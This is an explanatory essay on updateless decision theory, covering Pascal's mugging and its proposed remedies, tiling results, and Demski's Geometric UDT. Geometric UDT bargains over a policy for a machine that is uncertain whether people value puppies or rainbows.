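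The strongest assumption is that the agent expects its future choice to achieve at least as much as it would expect if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by allowing errors in the estimate, provided that they shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. One version of the result also requires the agent to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, which an agent with only one decision to make cannot do.

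A commenter on Demski's earlier essay doubted that updateless agents would generally keep their design. Suppose a person can either decide today whether an AI will take a certain action, or let the AI decide in a thousand years, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's choice probably resembles the choices of other humans, while the AI's would resemble those of other very advanced AIs. If other agents' choices matter, the two decisions could have different consequences even when they lead to the same action, so the person may not want to leave the decision to the AI. Demski replied that any theorem showing that agents keep their design has to assume that only the policy matters, and not how or when the agent arrives at it. The commenter thought this was a big assumption to make about real cases.

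*understanding trust project update* describes Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In the later paper, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent has to estimate the probability of this.

The 2025 paper also addresses bad priors, using a version of Omega's game in which the agent sees evidence first. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent initially considers every bias equally likely. The agent watches some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. If it loses that toss, Omega asks for $10. If it wins, Omega pays it $100, but only if it would have paid the $10 after losing.

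Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay only if its chance of losing is below 10/11. If all ten demonstration tosses are losses, its chance of losing the next is 11/12, so it refuses to pay.

Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should then pay no matter which tosses it saw, even ten losses in a row, because each one-percentage-point increase in its overall chance of paying adds 50 cents to its expected winnings and costs at most 10 cents.

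Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 takes evidence into account exactly when Omega does. The lizards are like the Omega that averages, since they judge the agent's behaviour on Earth regardless of the evidence it has there. More generally, an updateless agent acts on its evidence when its choice barely affects the expected utility of other branches or how probable the branches are.

They would like the same to hold for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but they haven't yet found conditions that would guarantee it. Such an agent may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs because it hasn't had time to think, and committing to follow them forever could be disastrous. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to an AI safety mentoring programme, Demski has since given less priority to combining updateless decision theory with learning, and now studies when agents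 that do update can trust each other.

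## Pascal's mugger and an agent that does not update

If the lizards' reward was large enough, it could outweigh everything an updateless agent knew about Earth. Agents that update have a related and better-known problem, Pascal's mugging. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's original version, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it.

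The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that maximises expected utility has to multiply the tiny probability that he is telling the truth by the number of lives.

A prior that favours simple worlds doesn't prevent this, even though each extra bit of description roughly halves a world's weight. If the stranger had threatened a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros), the threat would be negligible as long as his story took well over 332 bits to describe, which is plausible. But if he threatened a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros), the story would have to take more than a googol bits, and it takes far fewer because "googolplex" has a short definition. The number of lives at stake can therefore grow much faster than the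 weight shrinks.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise and used smaller numbers. His mugger asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the man having magic powers and keeping any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The promise is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 days.

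In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, since he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. The difficulty arises when stakes outgrow any penalty for complexity, which can happen without a mugger. Suppose the nth world in a list has a weight of 1/2ⁿ and a reward of 3ⁿ for some policy. Each term in the policy's expected utility is then 1.5 times the previous one, so the total is infinite. If two policies both have infinite totals, an agent can't choose between them by picking the higher total. Forecasts don't have this problem, because no world can give an observation a probability above 1.

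### Where the mugger would pay

When the stakes are finite, the agent's choice depends on which world the reward is in. Suppose first that the mugger asks for something worth one happy day and promises 10¹³ happy days in return, in his own world. Among the worlds where the agent hears this speech, those with an honest mugger hold 10⁻¹² of the weight. The promise therefore has an expected value of 10 days, which is more than the one day he asks for, so the agent hands it over.

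This is an ordinary bet, like the one on the biased coin, so an updater and an updateless agent make the same choice and respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose they ask the mugger to levitate a pebble and he makes an excuse, which a swindler is a thousand times as likely to do as a real magician. Among the worlds with this history, the share in which he is honest falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. Both agents refuse because his promise is then worth only a hundredth of a day.

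Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that someone with unlimited powers would hardly bother to ask for a wallet. If so, hearing the mugger's speech should lower the probability that he has such powers.

Now suppose the reward is in another world, which has a weight of 10⁻¹² and contains no alley and no mugger. A being there examines the agent's policy and gives out 10¹³ happy days if the policy is to pay muggers in the mugger's world. An updater that finds itself in the alley knows it isn't in the being's world, so it keeps its wallet. For an updateless agent, the being's reward still adds 10¹³ × 10⁻¹², or 10 days, to the expected value of paying. Paying subtracts at most one day, even if the alley has nearly all the weight, so the agent pays, for an expected net gain of at least 9 days.

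| Where the reward would be | What the agent has seen | Updater | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's world | Only his speech | Pays | Pays |
| The mugger's world | His speech and the excuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another world | The alley, which that world doesn't contain | Refuses | Pays |

The formula from Omega's game gives the protection threshold. If these are the only two worlds, the agent is protected in the alley only if the other world has at most one part in 10¹³ of the weight. Here it has one part in 10¹², which is too much. If the alley's weight were only one in a thousand, with the rest on worlds that don't affect the decision, the agent would give up as much as 10,000 days for the being's reward.

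### What a mugger gains by talking

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's original essay asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another replied that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. For an agent that updates, even a very slight connection between what muggers say and what they do can determine the choice when the stakes are this large.

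A speech can also affect what an updateless agent does, because its policy may specify a different action for histories that include the speech. But describing a generous being in another world doesn't give that world more weight. If that world has a weight of 10⁻¹² and the being rewards all payments to muggers, the agent would have paid without the description. If the weight is 10⁻²⁰, the reward adds a ten-millionth of a day, whatever anyone says. At most, a speech might alert an agent with limited computing power to a world it had overlooked.

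Only worlds that already have weight in the prior can influence the agent in this way, so exploiting it differs from exploiting an agent that updates. *Pascal's Mugging* describes an updater that a stranger could manipulate just by naming a large number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that the mugger could repeat the deal until the agent had nothing left. If the distant being rewards payments to men in black coats, anyone who works this out can put on a black coat and collect from the non-updating agent without deceiving it. The agent had planned the payment from the start and, by its own prior, expects to profit from it. It won't pay a second time unless the being also rewards second payments.

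A policy can also affect how many muggers turn up. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's original essay worried that once word got around, anyone could control him with a few unfounded claims about big numbers. An updateless agent considers this effect when it chooses a policy. If a policy of giving in attracts 20 swindlers who each take a day from it, the agent loses 20 days for an expected reward of 10, so it refuses. But if the promised reward were three times as large, the expected reward would be 30 days, and the agent would give in.

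Threats are easier to deal with than promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This answers Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not Bostrom's, who offers a trade. An updateless agent doesn't need a separate commitment, because refusing is already its best policy if muggers can foresee that it would refuse and threaten only people who would give in. As in the game of Chicken, the difficulty is an opponent who acts the same way whatever the agent's policy is. If one threat in 10¹² comes from someone who would make it regardless and really would kill 10¹³ people, refusing leads to ten expected deaths per threat.

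### Do opposite worlds cancel out?

Perhaps for every being that rewards paying, another rewards refusing. This is an old reply to Pascal's wager, and *Pascal's Mugging* mentions a version with a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. The rewards in the wager are all infinite, so it is easy to argue that they are the same size and cancel. Finite rewards have to match much more precisely to cancel.

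Suppose beings that reward complying with the mugger have a total weight of 10⁻¹², beings that reward refusing have 80 per cent as much, and each reward is 10¹³ days. Complying then has a net expected reward of 2 days, so the agent still gives up one day to comply. It would refuse only if the weight on beings that reward refusing were more than 90 per cent of the weight on those that reward complying. With a reward of 10³⁰ days, the two weights would have to match to within one part in 10¹⁸.

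Hiller and Hasan defend cancellation in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. A stranger points out that another figure in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. The mugger's trick was to mention one remote possibility and not its counterparts. Hiller and Hasan would still count a small risk when no equal chance of benefit offsets it, such as the slight increase in the risk of climate harm from driving a car. They concede that some of the remote possibilities in the alley may be objectively more likely than others, but they think Pascal has no reason to favour either side.

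Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of argument in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he says that the two sides won't balance exactly unless some mathematical requirement makes them. Even if the prior were perfectly balanced, the mugger's claim that he would save people, rather than kill them, would upset the balance. Hiller and Hasan's point about the wallet suggests that the mugger's words might count against him, but that would upset the balance too, in favour of refusing.

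In the case of the distant being, the agent's choice depends only on whether the prior itself is balanced. Under a simplicity prior, if "reward those who pay" takes one bit less to describe than "reward those who refuse", it has twice the weight, and half of its influence remains after cancellation. In the example above, that half is worth 5 days, so the agent pays. If the second description is shorter, the agent keeps its wallet, but for a reason unrelated to the encounter in the alley.

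No-mega rewards agents who would refuse Omega. *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes a magic box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A commenter calculated that, with a prize of 10 and a payment of 1, an agent should plan to refuse Omega if p is above 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The two don't cancel when they are equally likely, because No-mega always rewards an agent that would refuse, whereas the coin must land heads for Omega to reward an agent that would pay. Two worlds cancel only if their weights multiplied by their stakes are equal.

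Another participant added Metanomega, who rewards agents that would pay Omega. If Metanomega and No-mega are equally likely and offer the same prize, their effects cancel out, and the agent should pay Omega after all.

Meeting Omega doesn't reduce No-mega's weight for an updateless agent, although some participants thought that once Omega had appeared, No-mega was too unlikely to matter. No-mega rewards the agent for what it would do if it met Omega, and can do so in a world where Omega never appears. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* describes the difficulty with updating only on the meeting. If the agent updates on having met Omega, it seems it should also update on the coin. If it doesn't update on either, only the original prior matters, so any cancellation has to be in the prior already.

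In another discussion, a commenter argued that a simplicity prior favours Omega, because a description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega. If No-mega takes 100 more bits to describe, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. This is a good reason to neglect No-mega, but not to neglect a being that rewards agents for never giving money to anyone, since that being's rule doesn't mention Omega.

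The commenter who thought opposite lizards might cancel out argued that they have no systematic effect unless more of them reward a behaviour than penalise it. Arithmetic supports Demski's doubts about this. Suppose 10,000 beings each offer a reward worth a tenth of a day after weighting, and each is equally likely to favour paying or refusing, independently of the others. The rewards total 1,000 days, and the difference between the two sides is typically about 10 days, which is a tenth of a day times the square root of 10,000. About 99 per cent of the influence therefore cancels, but the remainder is still ten times what the agent would lose by paying.

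In about 46 per cent of such decisions, the remainder will favour paying by more than a day, so the agent will pay. The commenter was right that it has no general tendency to obey muggers, but its choices have little to do with what is good for it in its own world. The example also assumes that all the beings have equal influence. If stakes grow faster than weights shrink, a few worlds with enormous stakes can outweigh all the rest, and most of the cancellation disappears.

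### Limits on utility

Some philosophers accept that an agent should take these gambles. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives an example of how bad this can look. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails will condemn everyone on Earth to fifty years of excruciating pain. Satan will return with the same offer every fifty years, about 20 million times. Pascal accepts because the prize is so large, even though the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex.

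People often defend maximising expected utility by saying it will almost certainly work out best in the long run. Kosonen points out that the same reasoning favours refusing here, because Pascal's policy will almost certainly lead to a billion years of pain. This also weakens the defence of an updateless agent that sacrifices the world it is in. Its policy has the highest average utility under the prior, but that average may depend almost entirely on worlds that are nearly certain not to be real.

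One remedy is to cap utility. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a cap of 20 billion. Giving a mugger 20 is then worthwhile only if he has a better than one-in-a-billion chance of delivering. An agent that updates may eventually find evidence that raises his chance above that. But if the reward is in a world that an updateless agent can see it isn't in, no evidence can raise the weight the agent gives that world. A being with a weight of 10⁻¹² can then never add more than 0.02 to the value of a policy.

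But the limit applies to each world separately. If more than a thousand such beings reward the same payment, their combined rewards outweigh a cost of 20. A limit on utility also gives the agent little protection in a true world with a small weight if a much more probable world gains from the sacrifice, as in Omega's game, where utilities were between 0 and 1.

Limiting utility also causes problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal agent that reaches its maximum utility after a million years and then starves to death, because every further action is equally worthless. Kosonen proves that if the value of an outcome depends on the sum of everyone's welfare, bounded utilities can favour prospects that are worse for some people and better for nobody. However, she notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply that utility is bounded.

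### A penalty for influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing the probability of having great influence. Few people can be in a unique position to decide the fate of X others, so a randomly chosen person's chance of being in that position should be at most roughly one in X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If a mugger promises to save ten times as many lives, the probability that he can do it falls by a factor of ten, so the expected value of his promise does not increase.

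This isn't enough to keep the total finite, because one life from each of infinitely many possible promises still adds up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with a simplicity prior. If a world takes K bits to describe and gives the agent influence over X lives, its weight is at most 1/2ᴷ divided by X. Multiplying by X lives leaves at most 1/2ᴷ, and these terms add up to no more than 1 if the descriptions are written in a suitable way. The agent could then sacrifice at most 1/p lives in the true world for the sake of all the other worlds together, where p is the true world's weight, but that is still a million lives if p is one in a million.

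The penalty has an odd effect on an updater. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives and opens a blazing gap in the sky to prove his powers. The agent can come to believe that he has extraordinary powers, but not that he will save so many people. The agent would need more than a googol bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, and it is always more likely that its neurons misfired and produced the same experience by chance. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. If they are true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, so the agent has to reject the equations too.

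A weight this small satisfies Cromwell's rule but is no more useful than zero. If an agent that updates gave a prior of one in a googolplex to a coin being two-headed, it would need to see about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ heads in a row before it considered the coin as likely to be two-headed as fair.

Yudkowsky then noticed that the agent might pay anyway. If the gap in the sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the expected value of his promise from one life to a billion, even though the agent still thinks he is almost certainly lying. This makes the agent's response proportional to the evidence. Yudkowsky was uneasy about handing over money while believing the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he had no better proposal.

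If the mugger promised to save lives in his own world, an updateless agent would respond to the gap in the sky in the same way, because only worlds where the sky opens would affect that decision. If the lives were in another world, nothing the agent saw here would change the value of saving them, which would stay at one life or less. In that respect, the penalty works more reliably for an updateless agent.

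But the penalty can also apply to the true world. Yudkowsky estimates that about a hundred billion humans might be responsible for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and that the prior probability of being in such a position is around 10⁻⁶⁸. An updater can overcome this with about 226 bits of evidence, which its eyes can receive in a fraction of a second. An updateless agent leaves the weight at 10⁻⁶⁸ whenever another world's payoff depends on what it does here. The enormous stakes make up for this small weight in decisions that affect the whole future, but not in ordinary ones. The agent will sacrifice one life here to save one life in another world with a weight of 10⁻⁶⁷.

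*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about acting together. Because a solution to global warming could affect trillions of future people, anyone applying the penalty would have to start out thinking that humanity had almost no chance of finding one. Demski asks in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* whether a fair prior could mostly ignore "greedy" worlds, which depend on too much of what the agent does elsewhere, but he leaves the question open. Ignoring those worlds would target the lizards more directly than counting the people they affect.

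### Ignoring improbable worlds

A simpler remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. With a cutoff of one in a billion, the agent ignores the being with a weight of 10⁻¹². But an updateless agent divides possibilities so finely that ordinary worlds fall below a cutoff too. A cutoff of one in a hundred million would remove both worlds that decided the bet on the biased coin after 36 heads, and the agent would have no reason to bet.

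An updater can apply the cutoff after it has seen the tosses, when the probability that the coin is biased is over 99.9 per cent. An updateless agent that did the same would in effect be updating. Hiller and Hasan's mugger raises a similar problem. He might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, and although the probability for each instant is negligible, Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all.

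Rounding small probabilities down to zero also lets other people exploit the agent. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who treats any probability of one in twenty or less as zero. You offer him a game with a twenty-sided die, in which he wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses a fortune on a 20. He accepts because he treats the chance of a 20 as zero. Over twenty rolls, he has a 64 per cent chance of losing the fortune. Kosonen examines more careful ways of ignoring small probabilities and finds that some sequences of trades still pose a serious problem for them.

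Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities rather than merely improbable ones. An outcome is outlandish, in his sense, if it happens only in models of the world that the agent hardly believes. He would walk away from a man who promised to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. But he would give his pocket change to a warlord who promised to release medicine for millions of children if it snowed in Los Angeles at dawn a week later. Snow there is very unlikely, but it fits his understanding of how the world works, while magic would force him to abandon that understanding.

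This distinction depends on what the agent has already learned. Before the agent sees any evidence, a broad prior gives little weight to any particular set of physical laws, including the real ones. An updateless agent that applied Kaczmarek's rule at that point might dismiss the true world as outlandish. Waiting until it knew which laws were real would require it to update.

Another approach is to require only that an agent avoid stochastically dominated options, rather than maximise expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of its choice, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value also dominate their alternatives.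 Gambles that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme payoffs don't, so the agent may refuse them. An updateless agent could apply this rule to whole policies. The rule would then allow it to ignore the distant being, but would also allow it to pay.

If Yudkowsky actually saw a gap in the sky, he would reconsider his prior, but he would not do so because a mugger asked him to imagine one. He thinks that if something with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ seems to have strong evidence in its favour, the original number was probably a mistake. An updateless agent that never revises its weights can't do this, but an open-minded one can if, like Alice in the game of Chicken, it concludes that the world deserved more weight from the start.

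### How many worlds a prior can protect

It might seem safest to give every world a generous weight at the start, but the weights have to add up to 1. If n separate worlds each have a weight above t, their total weight is more than n × t. Since the total can't exceed 1,

n < 1/t

The earlier games show how restrictive this is:

| Loss in the true world and gain elsewhere | Protection threshold | Most worlds that can be above it |
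|---|---|---|
| $100 for $10,000 | About 99% | 1 |
| Alice's crash, 9 worse than swerving, for a gain of 1 | 10% | 9 |
| $990,000 for $10,000 | 1% | 99 |
| About $10 billion for $10,000 | One in a million | 999,999 |

The threshold from Omega's game is M/(M + c), where M is the gain elsewhere and c is the loss in the true world. With this threshold, the prior can protect fewer than 1 + c/M worlds. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, the prior can protect only one world. To protect a thousand, the loss in each would have to be more than 999 times the gain.

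Worlds count as separate here if the agent sees different things in them before it chooses. If it sees the same things in several worlds and would lose by the same action in all of them, their weights add up. The tails world in Omega's game could be divided into a trillion versions that differ only in the weather on Mars, and only their total weight would matter.

The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* appeals to humility by asking whether anyone could make 3↑↑↑3 statements as improbable as his own and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't. But he can't raise the probability of every such statement to allow for this, because his prior would then add up to more than 1. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reaches a similar conclusion about a mugger who might offer any whole number of dollars. There are infinitely many possible offers, so their probabilities can't all be above the same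 positive number.

Cromwell's rule requires only that weights be above zero, which is possible even for an infinite list of worlds, with weights of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. But whatever the threshold is, only finitely many worlds can have weights at or above it. If each bit of description halves a world's weight, a world needs a description of 19 bits or fewer to have a weight above one in a million. Nineteen bits are barely enough for two letters of ordinary text, which is far too little to describe the laws of physics.

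An updater doesn't have to divide its confidence in this way, because it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 after every history. It could become nearly certain of a different explanation after each of a trillion possible sequences of tosses. An updateless agent has a single total weight of 1 to divide among all its worlds. This limit matters only for worlds where the agent's losses would bring gains somewhere else.

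## Puppies and rainbows: guaranteeing every hypothesis a minimum

If a prior can't give every world enough weight to protect it, an agent could guarantee each world a minimum that doesn't depend on its weight. Demski proposes a guarantee of this kind in *Geometric UDT* (2025), using the example of a machine that has to find out what people value.

### A machine that will learn what people value

Suppose people are about to build a superintelligent machine and have narrowed human values down to two possibilities. In rainbow world, people value only rainbows, and filling the universe with them is worth 100. In puppy world, people value only puppies, which are harder to make, so filling the universe with them is worth only 90. Each world has a prior weight of one half. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will be able to tell which world it is in.

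Always making puppies has an expected utility of 45, always making rainbows has 50, and making what people value in each world has 95, so an updateless machine follows the evidence. As in the ordinary bet on a coin, what the machine does in one world doesn't affect the utility in the other.

### Nosy neighbours

In Demski's second version, people care about both worlds. If they value puppies, they want them in rainbow world exactly as much as in their own, and likewise for rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses about values "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to a user called Diffractor. The scores are now:

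| Policy | Score if people value rainbows | Score if people value puppies | Expected utility at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| What people value in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is to make rainbows everywhere, even after seeing that people value puppies. Compared with following the evidence, this gains 100 if people value rainbows and loses 90 if they value puppies. By the formula from Omega's game, the protection threshold is 100/190 (about 53 per cent) for puppy world and 90/190 (about 47 per cent) for rainbow world. The thresholds add up to 1, so no prior can put both worlds above their thresholds.

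In Demski's model, the value of one world can depend on what happens in another. The machine's utility function first checks which values people have and then counts puppies or rainbows. If puppy world contains facts about what the machine would have done in rainbow world, the count can include puppies there. For example, someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world. If mathematical statements are either true or false, mathematics itself contains a good enough description of both worlds.

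Some people may already have nosy values. For example, they may care about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical grid that evolves by simple rules, even when no computer is running them. Beliefs can have the same effect. Someone who cares only about puppy world may believe that a being there simulates rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what the machine does in the simulation. That person then has a reason to care what the machine does in rainbow world.

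Giving nosy hypotheses zero weight would solve the problem, but Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. He had suggested calling hypotheses that aren't nosy "nice neighbours", and a commenter objected that such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

Another commenter proposed telling the machine to match its own output to the values it observes, instead of promoting those values everywhere. This would restore the first version of the problem. But if people care about what happens elsewhere, the machine would ignore part of what they want.

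### Bargaining over a policy

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties negotiating over the machine's policy. Demski offers it as an explicit model of some ideas in open-minded updatelessness, which Macé and colleagues had developed for agents that revise their priors.

The first step is to divide the prior into hypotheses, here one for rainbows and one for puppies. The next is to work out what an updater would do. That policy is the fallback, which the machine follows if the parties can't agree on anything better. For every other policy, the machine calculates how much each hypothesis gains, meaning the policy's expected utility if that hypothesis is true, minus the fallback's. It then multiplies the gains together and chooses the policy with the highest product:

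choose the policy π that maximises Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, fallback)]

Here Π means the product over all hypotheses Hᵢ, and E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of policy π if Hᵢ is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It favours agreements that spread the gains. For example, it ranks gains of 6 and 5 above gains of 10 and 2, because their product is larger (30 against 20), even though their sum is smaller.

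In the nosy version, an updater makes whatever people value in the world it sees, so the fallback scores are 100 and 90. Let s be the amount of rainbow-making in the two worlds together, from 0 for none to 2 for rainbows everywhere, and let puppies take up the rest. The rainbow hypothesis scores 100s and the puppy hypothesis scores 90(2 − s). Their gains over the fallback are 100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s), and the product is

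−9,000 × (s − 1)²

This is never above zero, and it equals zero only when s is 1. Making extra rainbows means making fewer puppies, so there is no deal to make. The result is the fallback, in which the machine makes puppies for people who value puppies.

But the formula needs a restriction because, as one commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. If the machine made nothing, the losses would be 100 and 90, and their product, 9,000, would be higher than that of any policy in the table. Bargaining theory avoids this by considering only options that are at least as good as the fallback for every party. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) states this condition for bargaining between moral theories that a person is unsure about.

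Ties are also a problem. The machine could toss a coin and fill both worlds with rainbows on heads or puppies on tails. The expected scores are again 100 and 90, so the formula ranks this equal to the fallback, although puppy-lovers would have an even chance of getting nothing. The machine can avoid this by choosing the fallback when there is a tie, but in general the guarantee covers only expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly object that the Nash solution can rate splitting a charitable budget between two causes the same as staking the whole budget on a coin toss. Many people who don't know which cause matters more would prefer to split it.

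### What the guarantee costs

Now suppose the prior is 99 to 1 in favour of rainbows. An ordinary updateless machine will make rainbows everywhere, for an expected utility of 0.99 × 200, or 198, and leave puppy-lovers with nothing. The fallback hasn't changed, because three seconds of observation still show what people value. Geometric UDT therefore gives puppy-lovers 90, and its expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 90, or 99.9.

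| Prior weight of puppies | Expected utility of ordinary UDT | Expected utility of Geometric UDT | Puppy-lovers' score: ordinary UDT | Puppy-lovers' score: Geometric UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 95 | 0 | 90 |
| 10% | 180 | 99 | 0 | 90 |
| 1% | 198 | 99.9 | 0 | 90 |
| One in a million | About 200 | About 100 | 0 | 90 |

With a guaranteed minimum, a small weight again protects puppy-lovers, as it would if the machine were an updater, but expected value falls by about half. If q is the weight on puppies, the guarantee lowers expected value by 100 − 190q as long as q is below the threshold of 53 per cent. Halving an already small weight hardly changes this loss and doesn't change the protection at all. A hypothesis with zero weight is left out of the negotiation, so Cromwell's rule matters here for much the same reason as it does for an updater.

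The protection depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose the machine's observation identified people's values correctly only 80 per cent of the time. With a prior of 99 to 1, an updater that saw signs of puppy-lovers would still put the chance that people valued puppies at only about 4 per cent, so it would make rainbows. The fallback would guarantee puppy-lovers nothing. Demski suggests another possible fallback, Thompson sampling, in which the machine picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and acts on it. This would give puppy-lovers a small chance of getting puppies.

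Other fallbacks give the puppy hypothesis much less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely natural choice for moral theories, and one of their candidates is to pick a theory at random, with probability equal to its prior weight, and let it decide everything. In the 99-to-1 case, this would give the rainbow hypothesis 198 and the puppy hypothesis 1.8, and bargaining could not improve the result for both. The puppy-lovers' 90 comes from using an updater as the fallback, and bargaining adds nothing to it.

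In several of the earlier games, the guarantee makes an updateless agent behave just as an updater would. In Chicken, Alice can't plan to dare, because she would lose 9 if the predictor were crazy, so she swerves. The agent in the alley keeps its wallet, however much a being in another world would reward it for handing it over. The agent still bets after 36 heads, whatever reward it is offered by lizards who dislike bets on coins.

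Geometric UDT gives Demski's original lizards, who reward agents for acting like updaters, more influence than before. Suppose one hypothesis is Earth, including both results of Omega's coin flip, and the other is Lizard World. The fallback is to refuse Omega, which already earns the lizards' full reward. Paying Omega would gain $4,950 on Earth but forfeit that reward, so the machine refuses even if the reward is one cent and Lizard World has a weight of one in a million. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore such a small offer. Geometric UDT protects what an updater would get on Earth, but it lets the lizards block any improvement on that.

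### Deals that benefit both sides

Geometric UDT differs from updating when there are gains from trade between the hypotheses. Suppose puppies are three times as easy to make in rainbow world, and rainbows are three times as easy to make in puppy world. Filling rainbow world with puppies is then worth 270 to people who value puppies, and filling puppy world with rainbows is worth 300 to people who value rainbows.

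The fallback scores are still 100 and 90. If, in each world, the machine makes the opposite of what people there value, the scores rise to 300 and 270. The gains are 200 and 180, and their product, 36,000, is the highest available. Puppy-lovers would see only rainbows in their own world, but they care just as much about puppies in the other world, so by their own standards they are three times as well off as under the fallback.

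Demski also considers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior weight, so that a more probable hypothesis gets a better deal. With a prior of 99 to 1 for rainbows, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Score if people value rainbows | Score if people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 100 | 90 | 99.9 |
| Geometric UDT, unweighted | 300 | 270 | 299.7 |
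| Geometric UDT, weighted | 364 | 97.2 | 361.3 |
| Ordinary UDT | 400 | 0 | 396 |

Under the weighted version, the machine fills all of puppy world and 64 per cent of rainbow world with rainbows. Puppy-lovers get only slightly more than their guaranteed 90, and the guarantee now reduces expected utility by about 9 per cent instead of by half.

### A fair prior

Each of these bargains is also the best policy for an ordinary updateless agent with some other prior. Demski calls this other prior "fair" and the prior that people actually hold "honest".

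Maximising a product of positive gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A small change in one hypothesis's score changes that sum by the size of the change divided by the hypothesis's current gain. So if another policy had a higher total score, with each hypothesis weighted by one over its current gain, moving slightly towards that policy would increase the product. The machine can make such a move by randomising between the two policies. The chosen policy must therefore already have the highest weighted total, and rescaling the weights to sum to one makes them a prior.

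For the unweighted bargain, the weights are 1/200 for rainbows and 1/180 for puppies, which normalize to about 47 and 53 per cent. Under that prior, making the opposite of what people value in each world has an expected utility of about 284, compared with about 189 for filling both worlds with the same thing.

In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021) prove the same kind of result for experts who want the same outcomes but disagree about the facts. The experts' bargain matches the choice of a single planner whose beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to how much that expert expects to gain, so experts who are more pessimistic about the chosen treatment get more weight.

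They also show why it can matter that the experts bargain before seeing the evidence. In one example, two new medical procedures each help in a different state of the world and do more harm than good in the other. Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 2, and each of two experts is 90 per cent confident in a different state. If they agree on a rule in advance, they will adopt a procedure once the data are more than twice as likely in its favourable state as in the other. If they wait for the data before bargaining, the expert who doubts the procedure will veto it unless the data are more than 18 times as likely in that state. Both experts expect to do worse by waiting. Geometric UDT fixes the whole policy at the start, so later evidence doesn't lead to renegotiation.

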